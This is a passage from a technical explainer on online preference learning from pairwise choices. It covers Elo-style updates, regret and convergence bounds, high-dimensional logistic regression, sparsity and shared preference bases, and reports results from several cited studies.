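Elo ratings have used constant steps for decades, so they can be used to test this formula. Szczecinski reports the same result for ratings, from an earlier analysis of round-robin tournaments. On the chess scale, where 174 points correspond to one unit of utility, a coefficient K gives a rating a steady variance of 174K/2. In a simulation of 30 players over 200 runs, K averaged 20 and the variance was 1,762, against a predicted 1,740. With K fixed at 60, a step size of about 0.34, the variance was 5,807, against a predicted 5,220. The prediction was therefore about 1% too low for the smaller step and 10% too low for the larger one.

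In a match between near-equals, p(1 − p) is close to ¼, so the initial error in a rating shrinks by a factor of e every 4 × 174/K matches, which is about 35 matches at K = 20 and 12 at K = 60. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is to wait two or three times that long before treating the ratings as settled.

The noise limits how finely ratings can separate players. At K = 10, which FIDE uses for its strongest players, noise alone gives the difference between two ratings a standard deviation of about 42 points. A player who leads by 20 points is then only about 68% likely to be the better player. In FIDE's March 2026 list, adjacent players in the top 20 were all less than 20 points apart.

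Noise also tends to push predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The highest and lowest of a set of noisy estimates are usually extreme partly by chance, so an estimated gap is on average wider than the true gap. Szczecinski corrects for this by averaging the logistic function over the true gaps that could lie behind an estimated gap, assuming Gaussian distributions for both the noise and the players' strengths. This is approximately the same as dividing the estimated gap by a constant greater than 1 before applying the logistic function. The constant is larger when the noise has higher variance or the players' true strengths are closer together.

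In the simulation with K = 60, this formula gave a constant of 1.40, and a direct fit to the results gave 1.45. Dividing by 1.40 turns a gap of 2 into 1.43 and lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.81. The correction reduced the average log loss from 0.62 to 0.60. At K = 20, the constant was about 1.1 and the gain was too small to see. In practice, the direct fit is better because it is a logistic regression with a single unknown and doesn't require the designer to know either variance.

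Before the estimates have converged, the distortion is reversed. Ratings that all start at the same value are still too close together, and the best constant is below 1. Szczecinski used this to check for convergence in 5,719 men's international football matches from June 2018 to July 2024, rated with FIFA's version of Elo. If the ratings had converged, the constant should have been at least 0.78 (draws put it below 1 here), but the fitted value was 0.54. After those six years, 80% of the national teams had not played enough matches for their initial error to shrink by a factor of e. Weak teams rarely reach the tournaments where K is large. They mostly play friendlies, where K is 5 or 10, and at K = 10 it takes about 104 matches to shrink the error by that factor.

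A preference vector that starts at zero goes through the same two phases. At first, its predicted probabilities are too close to 50%. If the step size is constant, they later become too close to 0% or 100%. If a user answers ten questions a month, the vector may never leave the first phase.

Exact theorems about constant-step Elo are recent. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) still lists how it converges in the long run among questions that had "remained largely open". Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, study a version that caps ratings at ±M. They prove that if the ratings from an initial period are discarded and the rest are averaged over time, the averages are close to the true ratings with high probability. The error depends on η, the number of matches, and a measure of how well the schedule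 connects the players. This measure is zero if the players split into two groups that never play each other. For a wide range of schedules, the convergence rate matches the best known rates for refitting, up to logarithmic factors.

Averaging a constant-step estimate removes the wandering but leaves a small bias. In the steady state the updates cancel on average, so without the cap, each player's average predicted score equals their true expected score. But the average ratings are slightly off because the logistic function is curved. For example, if an estimated gap fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1, its mean has to be about 2.4 for the average prediction to match a true gap of 2. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti bound the squared bias by a multiple of the step size η, so a smaller step reduces it.

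### Prediction regret

All the results so far assume that the user's answers follow the model. A weaker kind of guarantee holds for any sequence of pairs and answers, even if the user constantly contradicts themselves. It concerns the prediction regret, which is the total log loss of the online estimates minus that of the best fixed vector chosen in hindsight. Each online estimate is scored on the next answer before the system learns from it.

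Let u be any fixed vector, let θ_t be the estimate before answer t, and let g_t = (p − y)x be the gradient of the log loss there. After the update θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηg_t, the squared distance to u is

‖θ_{t+1} − u‖² = ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2ηg_t·(θ_t − u) + η²‖g_t‖².

The loss is convex and so lies above its tangents, which means that g_t·(θ_t − u) is at least as large as the amount by which θ_t's loss on this answer exceeds u's. The gradient is never longer than R. Substituting both facts and adding up over T answers makes the distances cancel in succession, and for an estimate that starts at zero this leaves

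regret against u ≤ ‖u‖²/(2η) + ηTR²/2.

The first term comes from starting in the wrong place, and the second comes from taking steps that are too large. The two terms are equal when η = ‖u‖/(R√T), which makes the bound R‖u‖√T.

The regret per answer therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. With R = 1 and a best vector of length 2, the bound is 0.02 per answer after 10,000 answers. After 100 answers it is 0.2, which is large compared with 0.693, the log loss from giving each option probability 1/2. If no fixed vector predicts the user well, low regret only means that the online estimates predict about as badly as the best fixed vector.

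### Why averaging works so well

When the pairs and answers are drawn independently from one source, the regret bound also limits the expected loss on future answers. A vector's excess loss is its expected log loss on a new answer minus the lowest expected log loss that any vector achieves. Because the loss is convex, the excess loss of the averaged estimate after N answers is at most the expected regret divided by N, which is of order 1/√N.

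Bach proves that the same averaged estimate often converges much faster. The theorem uses a constant step of 1/(2R²√N), where R is again the greatest length of x and N is the number of answers, which the designer must fix in advance. The excess loss is always at most of order 1/√N. When μ, the smallest curvature at the best vector, is larger than about R²/√N, the excess loss improves to order R²/(μN). The step size doesn't depend on μ, so the designer doesn't need to know μ to get the faster rate.

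The slower rate requires only convexity and bounded gradients. The faster one also uses the self-concordance of the logistic loss, which limits how quickly its curvature can change. The curvature p(1 − p) changes with the gap at the rate p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is never larger in size than p(1 − p). So when the gap changes by s, the curvature changes by a factor of at most e^s.

The proof uses the fact that the estimate's total movement is the sum of its updates. The average gradient along the path is therefore the distance between the first and last estimates divided by ηN. Bach shows that this distance stays bounded on average, so with η proportional to 1/√N the average gradient is of order 1/√N. Randomness in the individual answers adds an error of the same order.

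The next step replaces the average of the gradients with the gradient at the averaged estimate. The two would be equal if the curvature were constant. Self-concordance limits their difference to R times the excess loss, which is of order 1/√N by the slower rate already established. The squared gradient at the averaged estimate is therefore of order R²/N.

Finally, a small gradient must imply a small excess loss. This can fail on a nearly flat function, where the minimum may be far away, but self-concordance keeps the curvature near the best vector from falling far below μ. If the gradient's norm is at most 3μ/(4R), the excess loss is at most twice the squared norm divided by μ, which gives the rate R²/(μN).

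The theorem gives a weak forecast for one user. With 20 features, R² = 20 and μ = 0.2, the condition for the faster rate requires about 10,000 answers. The full bound also multiplies R²/(μN) by a factor of at least 15⁴, or about 50,000. Bach points to a more encouraging result for large N. If the model is correct, the excess loss of the averaged estimate eventually falls in proportion to d/N, exactly as it does for refitting on all the answers, even though averaging uses each answer only once.

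If the designer doesn't know N, the system can hold the step size constant from answer 2^k to answer 2^(k+1), then divide it by √2 for the next stretch. An average over the whole history includes the poor early estimates, so for a user who gives only a few dozen answers it may be worse than the latest estimate. Leaving the first part of the history out of the average, as Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti do, reduces this problem.

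### Constants that grow exponentially

The curvature factor p(1 − p) equals 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), so it shrinks like e^(−|z|) at large gaps. If the user's vector can have length up to B, the gap can reach BR and the curvature factor can fall to about e^(−BR). A proof that relies on this worst case has a constant of order e^(BR). Li and colleagues call the inverse of the smallest curvature factor κ. κ is 57 if gaps go up to 4, and about 22,000 if they go up to 10. The bounds on bias and variance for Elo contain similar factors, e^(4M) and e^(2M), where M is the cap on the ratings.

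Longer vectors are harder to learn, since a user with strong and consistent tastes gives predictable answers. But the worst case exaggerates the difficulty, because few pairs have a gap near the maximum. Suppose the difference vectors are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the user's vector θ has length 2, so that the gaps have a standard deviation of 2. The average curvature is then about 0.15 in directions at right angles to θ and 0.06 along θ, compared with 0.25 if every pair were a tie. The system learns the length of θ more slowly than its direction, but by a modest factor. Bach likewise calls the exponential lower bound on μ overly pessimistic and says that μ is much larger in practice.

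The exponential factor is harder to dismiss for prediction regret when the answers can be arbitrary. The online Newton step, a method that uses curvature, reduces the growth of regret from √T to log T. According to *Second Order Methods for Bandit Optimization and Control* (2024), its regret bound contains a factor exponential in the maximum allowed length of the vector. In 2012, Brendan McMahan and Matthew Streeter asked whether a method could avoid this factor. Later work showed that a method that must predict with a single vector each time cannot avoid it in the worst case, but one that averages the predictions of many vectors can.

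### Second-order updates

The plain update uses the same step size in every direction. A second-order update keeps a running matrix of the curvature so far and multiplies each step by its inverse. The estimate then moves less in directions that many earlier answers have tested than in new ones.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Online Stochastic Linear Optimization under One-bit Feedback*, apply a variant of the online Newton step to the logistic model. Their system shows one option at a time and observes a yes or no, but the same update works with difference vectors. They scale the vectors to length at most 1 and assume a known upper limit B on the length of θ. The matrix Z starts as λI, a multiple of the identity. Each answer then takes three steps:

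1. Add cxxᵀ to Z, where c = 1/(4(1 + e^B)).
2. Move the estimate by Z⁻¹(y − p)x.
3. If the estimate is now longer than B, replace it with the nearest vector of allowed length, with distance measured by Z.

The constant c is a lower bound on the curvature factor, so Z never overstates the information in the answers. With high probability, (θ̂ − θ)ᵀZ(θ̂ − θ), where θ̂ is the estimate, stays below a multiple of d log t after t answers, for all t simultaneously. The true θ then lies in an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in well-tested directions. The weakness is that c can be far below the actual curvature factor. At B = 4, c is 0.0045, while a tie has a curvature factor of 0.25, so Z gives a tie less than a fiftieth of its actual weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the resulting exponential dependence on B and conjecture that it can be made polynomial.

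Their experiments used simulated answers with 10 and 100 features. Because their method does not store past answers, it lost more utility through poor options, by a constant factor, than a method that refits on the whole history in every round. But the true vector had length 1 in every experiment, so no gap exceeded 1. The simulations therefore do not show how the method performs on users with strong preferences, for whom the exponential factor would matter.

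Li and colleagues replace the worst-case constant with the curvature at the estimate itself. Their method, one-pass online mirror descent, also starts from a matrix λI and handles each answer as follows:

1. Compute p, the surprise and the curvature p(1 − p)xxᵀ at the current estimate.
2. Add η times this curvature to a temporary copy of the matrix.
3. Move the estimate by η times the inverse of the temporary matrix times (y − p)x, and project it back if it has become too long.
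4. Compute the curvature again at the new estimate, add it to the permanent matrix, and discard the answer.

Step 2 comes from approximating the latest answer's loss by a parabola, whose minimum the system can compute directly. An earlier method used the exact loss and had to search for the minimum after each answer. Recomputing the curvature in step 4 makes the permanent matrix closely approximate the information matrix.

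The proof gives an ellipsoid whose width, measured with the permanent matrix, grows with √d and the logarithm of t and has no factor of κ. On a scale that ignores the curvature factor, the error bound is proportional to √(κd), compared with κ√d in earlier analyses of refitting. If gaps go up to 10, the new bound is about 150 times smaller. This compares only the proven bounds, and the actual errors of the two methods may be close.

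The theorem's settings are also impractical. For 4,096 features, with θ and the feature vectors no longer than 1, the theorem sets λ above one million. Each answer adds at most 1 to the matrix in any direction, so it would take more than a million answers for the data to outweigh this starting value. In their experiments, Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and approximated the matrix calculations, so the results support the idea of the method more than the theorem.

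On 30,000 randomly chosen pairs of chatbot replies, the one-pass method reached a lower loss and a higher accuracy than a reward model trained with ordinary stochastic gradient steps, and its lead was largest during the first 10,000 pairs. When the system selected 6,400 pairs itself, the one-pass method reached 70.4% accuracy in 1,489 seconds, while refitting with its own selection rule reached 69.8% in 4,982 seconds. The one-pass method therefore took less than a third of the time, with a small difference in accuracy given standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 points over five runs.

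The computation needed for a second-order update grows with the square of the number of features, d, but not with the number of past answers. After each answer, the system can update the inverse matrix in a few times d² operations, plus the projection. For 20 features the matrix has 400 entries and the work is trivial, so there is little reason to accept the plain update's slow convergence in some directions. For 4,096 features the matrix has almost 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes per user at 32-bit precision, about 4,000 times as much as θ alone. Li and colleagues avoided storing it by using conjugate gradients, which finds the step from repeated products of the matrix with a vector. Bach describes an online Newton method, developed with Éric Moulines, that takes no more computation per answer than the plain update and still reaches a rate of 1/N, though under extra assumptions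 about how the difference vectors vary.

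## What can be learned when there are more features than answers?

A neural network's embedding may describe each reply with 4,096 numbers, but few users will answer 4,096 questions. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so 50 answers cannot determine thousands of separate weights. The system may still predict the user's choices well, depending on how the options vary and what the designer assumes about θ.

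### The span of the difference vectors

The estimate starts at zero, and every update adds a multiple of the latest difference vector. After n answers the estimate is therefore a weighted sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. The set of all such sums is the span of the difference vectors, a subspace with at most n dimensions. Shrinkage only scales the sum down, and averaging combines several such sums, so the estimate stays in the span. It also stays there after further passes over the same answers, and under second-order updates that start from a multiple of the identity matrix.

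Suppose there are 50 answers and 1,000 features, and the true vector θ points in a random direction. On average, each of 1,000 perpendicular directions accounts for a thousandth of θ's squared length, so the 50 directions of the span account for 5%. The estimate θ̂ lies in the span, so θ̂·θ = θ̂·Pθ, where Pθ is the part of θ inside the span. This product is at most ‖θ̂‖‖Pθ‖, so the cosine of the angle between θ̂ and θ is at most ‖Pθ‖/‖θ‖, which is about √0.05 ≈ 0.22.

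If new difference vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, two vectors with cosine c rank a fraction 1 − arccos(c)/π of pairs the same way. A cosine of 0.22 gives 57%, barely better than guessing. The plain update does worse because it uses noisy choices rather than the gaps themselves. With small steps and gaps that have a standard deviation of 2, its cosine with θ is about 0.13, and it matches θ's ranking on 54% of new pairs. Raising the 57% ceiling to 75% would take 500 answers.

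### Effective dimension

This calculation assumes that options vary equally in all 1,000 directions, which real options rarely do. Longer replies tend to have more examples, headings and caveats, so many features vary together. If nearly all the variation lies in five directions, the next difference vector will lie mostly in those five, and the rest of θ will hardly affect the gap. A random θ has only 0.5% of its squared length in five directions, so the cosine between the estimate and θ cannot be much above 0.07, but the system could still predict almost every gap.

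Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, make this precise for a learner that takes one constant-size step per observation and averages its estimates. In linear regression the observation is a number and not a choice, but the update has the same form. Let sᵢ be the average squared size of x along its i-th principal direction. After N steps, the mean error in that direction has shrunk by a factor of roughly e^(−ηNsᵢ). The learner has therefore made real progress in the k directions where ηNsᵢ is at least 1, and each of them adds about as much noise as one ordinary weight. In the other directions the estimate has barely moved from zero, so it has picked up little noise. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) combines the two groups in one formula for the effective dimension:

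D = k + Σ (ηNsᵢ)², summed over the other directions.

The noise in the averaged estimate raises the expected loss in proportion to D/N, so D takes the place of the number of features d. But a small D does not guarantee good predictions, because each unlearned direction adds an error of about sᵢ times the squared weight of θ along it. The table compares two sets of options, both with 1,000 features, 50 answers, a total variance of 1 and η = 1/6.

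| | Variance spread evenly | 90% of variance in five directions |
|---|---|---|
| ηNsᵢ | 0.008 everywhere | 1.5 in the five, 0.0008 elsewhere |
| Directions with ηNsᵢ ≥ 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Effective dimension D | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| Variance in the other directions | 100% | 10% |

When the variance is spread evenly, the noise is low only because the estimate has hardly left zero.

Zou and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to constants. For binary choices, the curvature factor p(1 − p) is at most ¼, so learning is at least four times slower at the same step size. The theory for binary choices is also less exact. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the sharp results for linear regression rely on a fixed curvature, whereas the curvature of the log loss changes as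 the estimate moves.

The number of features, d, affects the bound on prediction regret, R‖u‖√T, through the length of u, so the bound doesn't contradict the span argument even though d doesn't appear in it. If difference vectors of length 1 are spread evenly over 1,000 directions, gaps with a standard deviation of 2 require a u of length 2√1000, or about 63. The bound per answer then falls below 0.693, the log loss of an even guess, only after about 8,300 answers. If the same variation lies in five directions, a u of length 4.5 is enough, and the bound per answer falls below 0.693 after about 42 answers.

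Real options lie between these extremes. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) embedded films and responses to moral dilemmas in 4,096 dimensions. Their figures imply that the best ten directions account for about 26% of the variance between options for the dilemmas and 31% for the films. These shares are large for ten directions out of 4,096, though the 100 films could differ in at most 99 directions.

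### Separation

The answers are separable if some vector v gives a positive gap whenever the user picked the first option and a negative gap whenever the user picked the second. Lengthening v then brings the total log loss ever closer to zero, as with the spreadsheet user's three choices, so no finite vector minimizes it. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) discusses Albert and Anderson's theorem that a finite best fit exists exactly when the answers overlap, meaning that every vector except zero gets at least one answer right and at least one wrong.

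When there are at least as many features as answers, the answers are almost always separable. The system can require a gap of exactly 1 in every pair where the user picked the first option and −1 in every other pair. With 50 answers and 1,000 features, this gives 50 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which have a solution whenever the difference vectors are linearly independent. This is true even if the user chose at random, so a perfect fit to the history is no evidence that the system has learned anything.

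In the 1960s Thomas Cover worked out how many random answers it takes before a perfect fit becomes unlikely. If the choices are coin tosses and the difference vectors have no special alignment, the probability that some preference vector with d features fits all n answers equals the probability that n − 1 fair tosses produce fewer than d heads. For 20 features, this is 97% with 30 answers, 50% with 40 and under 1% with 60. The threshold is two answers per feature, and the drop around it gets sharper as d grows.

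Answers that reflect real preferences are easier to separate than coin tosses, because θ itself already fits most of them. Candès and Sur find the exact threshold for Gaussian features. As n and d grow together, a finite best fit exists if d/n is below

h = min over t of E[max(0, Z − tV)²]

and doesn't exist if d/n is above it. Z is a standard normal variable. V is the size of the gap in standard deviations, with a plus sign if the user picked the option with the higher utility and a minus sign otherwise. The threshold depends on θ only through the standard deviation of the gaps. When that is zero, the formula gives Cover's two answers per feature. Evaluating it numerically gives about 2.9 answers per feature for a standard deviation of 2, and about 4.5 for a standard deviation of 4. The more consistent the user, the more answers a finite fit requires.

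In simulations with 4,000 answers, the boundary between data sets with and without a finite fit almost exactly matched the formula. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of feature distributions and to other models of binary choice.

### Weights that are too large

Even when the fit is finite, its weights can be much too large. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression*, simulated 4,000 answers with 800 features and gaps with a standard deviation of 2.24. The fitted weights were centred on 1.499 times the true ones, as the paper's new theory predicts, whereas textbook theory says they should be centred on the true ones. With ten answers per feature, a ratio that many practitioners consider safe, the factor was still 1.168. Features that took only the values 0, 1 and 2 before standardization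 gave the same bias as Gaussian ones.

At five answers per feature, a true gap of 2 becomes an estimated gap of 3 on average, which raises the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.95. The estimate is also noisy. The standard deviation of a single weight was about 4.75 in the simulation, compared with the textbook value of 2.66 from the inverse of the information matrix. Together, the errors in the weights add a random error with a standard deviation of about 2.1 to the estimated gap on a new pair, on top of the inflation. The ranking is less affected than the probabilities, and the estimated gap still has the same sign as the true gap under θ in roughly 82% of new pairs.

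If the designer knows the factor, dividing the estimate by it removes the inflation. The factor depends only on d/n and the standard deviation of the gaps, and Sur and Candès estimate that standard deviation from the data. They discard answers at random until the remaining ones become separable, then use the threshold formula to find the standard deviation at which this would happen. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the theory to correlated features. The correction does not help a new user, because it does not apply on the side of the threshold where no finite fit exists (*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, 2023).

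### What happens in a single pass

These results apply to a system that refits until the loss stops falling. A learner that takes one step per answer keeps a finite estimate, because each step is shorter than ηR. The estimate can still be far too long if the steps are too large for the features. With 1,000 features of variance 1, a difference vector has a squared length of about 1,000, so a step with η = 0.1 and a surprise of 0.5 changes the gap for that pair by about 50. The step size must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/R² as features are added.

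The problem returns when the learner goes over stored answers again. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that on separable data the direction of the estimate converges to the max-margin vector, the unit vector that makes the smallest correct gap as large as possible. This convergence is very slow. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), late training mostly lengthens the vector while its direction slowly turns.

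Extra steps of gradient descent can make predictions worse. Wu and colleagues ran gradient descent on 1,000 simulated answers with 2,000 features. Log loss and error rate on new data were low partway through, then rose as the estimate began to fit every answer. They prove that with a well-chosen stopping time, the log loss approaches the best possible value as the number of answers grows. If gradient descent runs to convergence on separable answers, the expected log loss on new answers goes to infinity. Rescaling a fully fitted vector wouldn't solve the problem either. For one class of problems, any vector that fits every answer needs exponentially many answers to reach a low error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

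Wu and colleagues' theorems concern gradient steps on the whole data set, with a stopping time that depends on the unknown θ. A single pass also stops early, after N small steps, but the proofs don't cover it. They compare the estimate after t steps of size η with a full fit that has a shrinkage penalty of 1/(ηt) on the average loss. The two vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. By analogy, one pass over N answers resembles a full fit with a penalty of 1/η on the total loss, so choosing a small step size is much like assuming in advance that the weights are small.

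### Remedies and what they assume

Explicit shrinkage makes this assumption visible, since a strength of λ corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ on each weight. It keeps the fit finite and suits a user whose taste depends a little on many features. But it corrects the length of the estimate much more than its direction. The fitted vector stays in the span, so with 50 answers and 1,000 features its cosine with a random θ still cannot exceed 0.22.

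To get past that ceiling, the designer has to assume something about the direction of θ. One option is to assume sparsity, meaning that only a few features matter to this user. Someone choosing a phone may care about price, camera and design, and ignore where the factory is. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that if only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best achievable squared error in the utility gaps is of order k log(d/k)/n, compared with d/n without sparsity. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerator falls from 1,000 to about 46, ignoring constants.

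Trying every set of k features would take far too long. A practical method instead penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, with a strength proportional to 1/√n. It does nearly as well as that search if the features are not too strongly correlated. An online version moves every weight a fixed small distance towards zero after each gradient step and sets any weight that would cross zero to zero. Setting individual weights to zero takes the estimate out of the span, so the 0.22 ceiling no longer applies.

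Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on human choices between chatbot replies, using 2,048 fixed features from a Llama model. It raised accuracy by at least 3% over a fit with no penalty, and kept about 4.5% of the weights with 800 answers and 7.5% with 3,200. This increase suggests that the true vector is not very sparse and that the penalty keeps as many features as the data can support. The test doesn't show that sparsity beats squared-length shrinkage, because the comparison model had no penalty of either kind. Sparsity may also suit embeddings poorly, because it depends on the choice of axes, and a person's few concerns need not line up with a network's coordinates.

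Early stopping makes roughly the same assumption as shrinkage. It adds no term to the update, but a system that makes several passes over the answers has to hold some back to decide when to stop, and a new user has given only a few.

The designer can also project every difference vector onto K chosen directions and learn only K weights. With K = 10, the 50 answers provide five per weight, which is usually enough for a finite fit. However, the system cannot learn any part of θ outside those directions, no matter how many answers it receives. Principal components, the directions in which the options vary most, are an easy choice, but people may care about something that varies little. Directions learned from other people's choices avoid this problem when enough of those choices are available.

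### Dividing credit between correlated features

Even with few features, one choice cannot show which of several differences caused it. Suppose that in every pair the spreadsheet user sees, the longer answer has one more example and 100 more words, so x is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The user's choices then depend only on the sum of the two weights, which is 0.5 for the true vector (1, −0.5). The gradient update starts from zero and always changes both weights equally, so it moves towards (0.25, 0.25). Squared-length shrinkage also favours equal weights, while a sparsity penalty is the same for (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and any split between them. All of these estimates predict choices on such pairs correctly. But (0.25, 0.25) describes a user who likes long answers, so its predictions will be wrong when two answers differ only in length.

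A learner needs many answers to separate the weights of two features that are almost perfectly correlated. If the features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, the difference vectors have 39 times as much variance along the sum of the features as along their difference. Learning how the total weight is split between the two features therefore takes about 39 times as many answers as learning the total.

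This matters most when the system uses its estimate to create new options. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant features and noisy answers both lead preference learners to reward the wrong things. Optimizing the learned utility then produced behaviour unlike anything in the training pairs, with high estimated utility and low true utility. An assistant that writes ever longer answers for the spreadsheet user would make the same mistake.

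Pairs that break the correlation help, if the system can find them. The system can also ask about the features directly. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), a user who compares two mushrooms also says which one has the better size or colour. Each of these replies works like a choice between two options that differ in only one feature, so it updates only that feature's weight. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about features to comparisons between a car's possible trajectories and identified the correct utility faster than comparisons alone. Participants agreed to answer the extra questions even though they meant more work. This method requires features that people understand, so it doesn't work with the coordinates of an embedding.

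### Named dimensions and user corrections

Wojtowicz and colleagues try to give an embedding features that people can discuss. A language model reads pairs of options, writes reasons for choosing each one, and condenses the reasons into a short list of named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The model then judges which of two options ranks higher on each dimension. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the 4,096-dimensional embedding that best matches those judgments. The system projects each difference vector onto ten such directions and learns a weight for each.

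The names also let users correct the system. After a choice, the screen shows three inferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". In one version the user keeps or removes each inference, and in another the user sets it to one of five levels, which for films range from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system averages these responses into a vector θ̄ and adds the penalty (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖² to the log loss. This is a Gaussian prior centred on θ̄ instead of zero, and μ sets its weight relative to the choices.

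Two preregistered experiments had participants recruited online, 450 for moral dilemmas and 449 for films. Each participant made 20 choices. In each experiment, about a third of participants only made choices, a third could also keep or remove inferences, and a third could also change the level of the inferences. The table gives the change in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points. The "tuned" columns use penalty settings selected using other participants' data, and the "live" columns use the settings from the experiment itself.

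| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against ten random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Adding keep-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Adding five-level feedback | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The advantage over random directions is large and statistically significant in all four columns, but random directions are a weak baseline because ten of them capture on average only 0.24% of the squared length of a vector in 4,096 dimensions. Compared with the ten largest principal components, which are a fairer baseline, the named dimensions were more accurate on dilemmas and about equally accurate on films. For films, then, most of the gain probably comes from restricting the fit to a few directions with a lot of variation, and the names make the result readable to people.

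The gain from corrections is less certain. Three of the four improvements are significant with tuned settings, but only the one from keep-or-remove feedback on dilemmas is significant with the live settings. Corrections helped most after the first few choices, when the choices had provided little information, and their advantage shrank as choices accumulated.

Twenty choices for ten weights is only two answers per feature, and at that ratio a linear model can perfectly fit even random answers half the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated users whose preferences fit the model perfectly and who had only two or three nonzero weights out of ten. After 20 choices and no corrections, the system correctly predicted about 59% of these users' held-out choices on dilemmas and 65% on films.

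In the films experiment, participants who could keep or remove inferences clearly preferred the profile summary that used their feedback, although the feedback had not improved predictive accuracy. A user's approval of a profile is therefore poor evidence that the estimated vector is right.

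## How can other users' choices speed up learning?

A new user may answer only twenty questions, but a service with thousands of earlier users has plenty of evidence about how tastes vary. If most people who like worked examples also dislike long answers, a single choice of a shorter answer is evidence about the user's weights for both length and worked examples. A system can use these patterns by restricting the new user's vector to combinations of a few directions learned from earlier users, or by starting with an estimate based on those users and updating it as the new user answers.

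### A shared basis

A shared basis is a matrix V with d rows and a small number K of columns, each a direction in feature space. User u's preference vector is θ_u = Vw_u, the sum of the columns weighted by the user's K coordinates, w_u. The system learns V from many users' choices, then holds it fixed and learns only w_u for each new user.

The utility gap is now z = (Vw)·x = w·(Vᵀx), so its gradient with respect to w is Vᵀx, and the update becomes

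w ← w + η(y − p)Vᵀx.

This is the plain update with K features in place of d. The log loss is still convex in w, and the results on step sizes apply with Vᵀx as the difference vector. The preference vector moves by η(y − p)VVᵀx. If the columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, VVᵀx is the part of x that lies in their span, so the system makes the plain update without the part the basis can't represent.

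Suppose earlier users' vectors were all multiples of (1, −0.5), so that people who like examples dislike length and vice versa. V then has the single column (1, −0.5). A new user sees two answers with equally many examples, the first 200 words shorter, and picks the first, so x = (0, −2) and Vᵀx = 1. Starting from zero with η = 0.5, the user's coordinate becomes 0.25 and the preference vector becomes (0.25, −0.125). The plain update would have given (0, −0.5), leaving the weight on examples at zero.

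With 4,096 features and 1,000 users, storing a separate vector for each user takes about 4.1 million numbers. A basis of eight directions takes 32,768 numbers for V and 8,000 for the users' coordinates, about a hundredth as many. The system can also compute the eight numbers Vᵀφ once for each option, and each update then takes about 16 multiplications.

### Fitting the basis

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits a shared basis for language models. Recommender systems had long used a similar method on tables of users and items, but a language model keeps writing new replies, so there is no fixed list of items. LoRe therefore learns a function of each reply's embedding. In the simplest version, a frozen reward model supplies the embedding φ, and LoRe fits V and all users' coordinates together. It minimizes the sum of the users' average log losses, so a person with 500 answers counts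 no more than a person with 10. For a new user, LoRe keeps V and fits only w to that user's few answers.

Fitting V and w jointly is not a convex problem. Changing the sign of both leaves every prediction the same, but the midpoint between the two solutions is zero, which predicts 50% for every pair. This is a good reason to fit V offline, where the system can make several attempts, and to update only w online.

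LoRe also requires each user's coordinates to be non-negative and add up to one, so every preference vector is a weighted average of the columns. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* drops this requirement and splits the coordinates into w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the user's deviation. The fit shrinks Vw̄ and the deviations Vδ_u with separate penalties. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves only the common taste, so comparing the model with and without the deviations measures how much the personal part adds.

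On two large sets of human choices, adding each user's personal deviations to the common direction did not measurably improve predictions. PRISM has choices by about 1,500 people from 75 countries on value-laden prompts, and Community Alignment has choices by 15,000 people in five countries. For 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 pairs each, the common direction predicted held-out choices about 3 percentage points better than the pretrained reward model. Adding the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Removing the penalty on the deviations, or fitting only people with at least 250 pairs, did not help. In both data sets, a user's own vector predicted that user's choices no better than the vector of another user chosen at random.

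New users did not benefit either. In a test with 60 people whose choices were not used to fit V or w̄, learning a deviation from a few answers never did better than using the common vector.

| Answers from the new user | Common vector only | With the user's own deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

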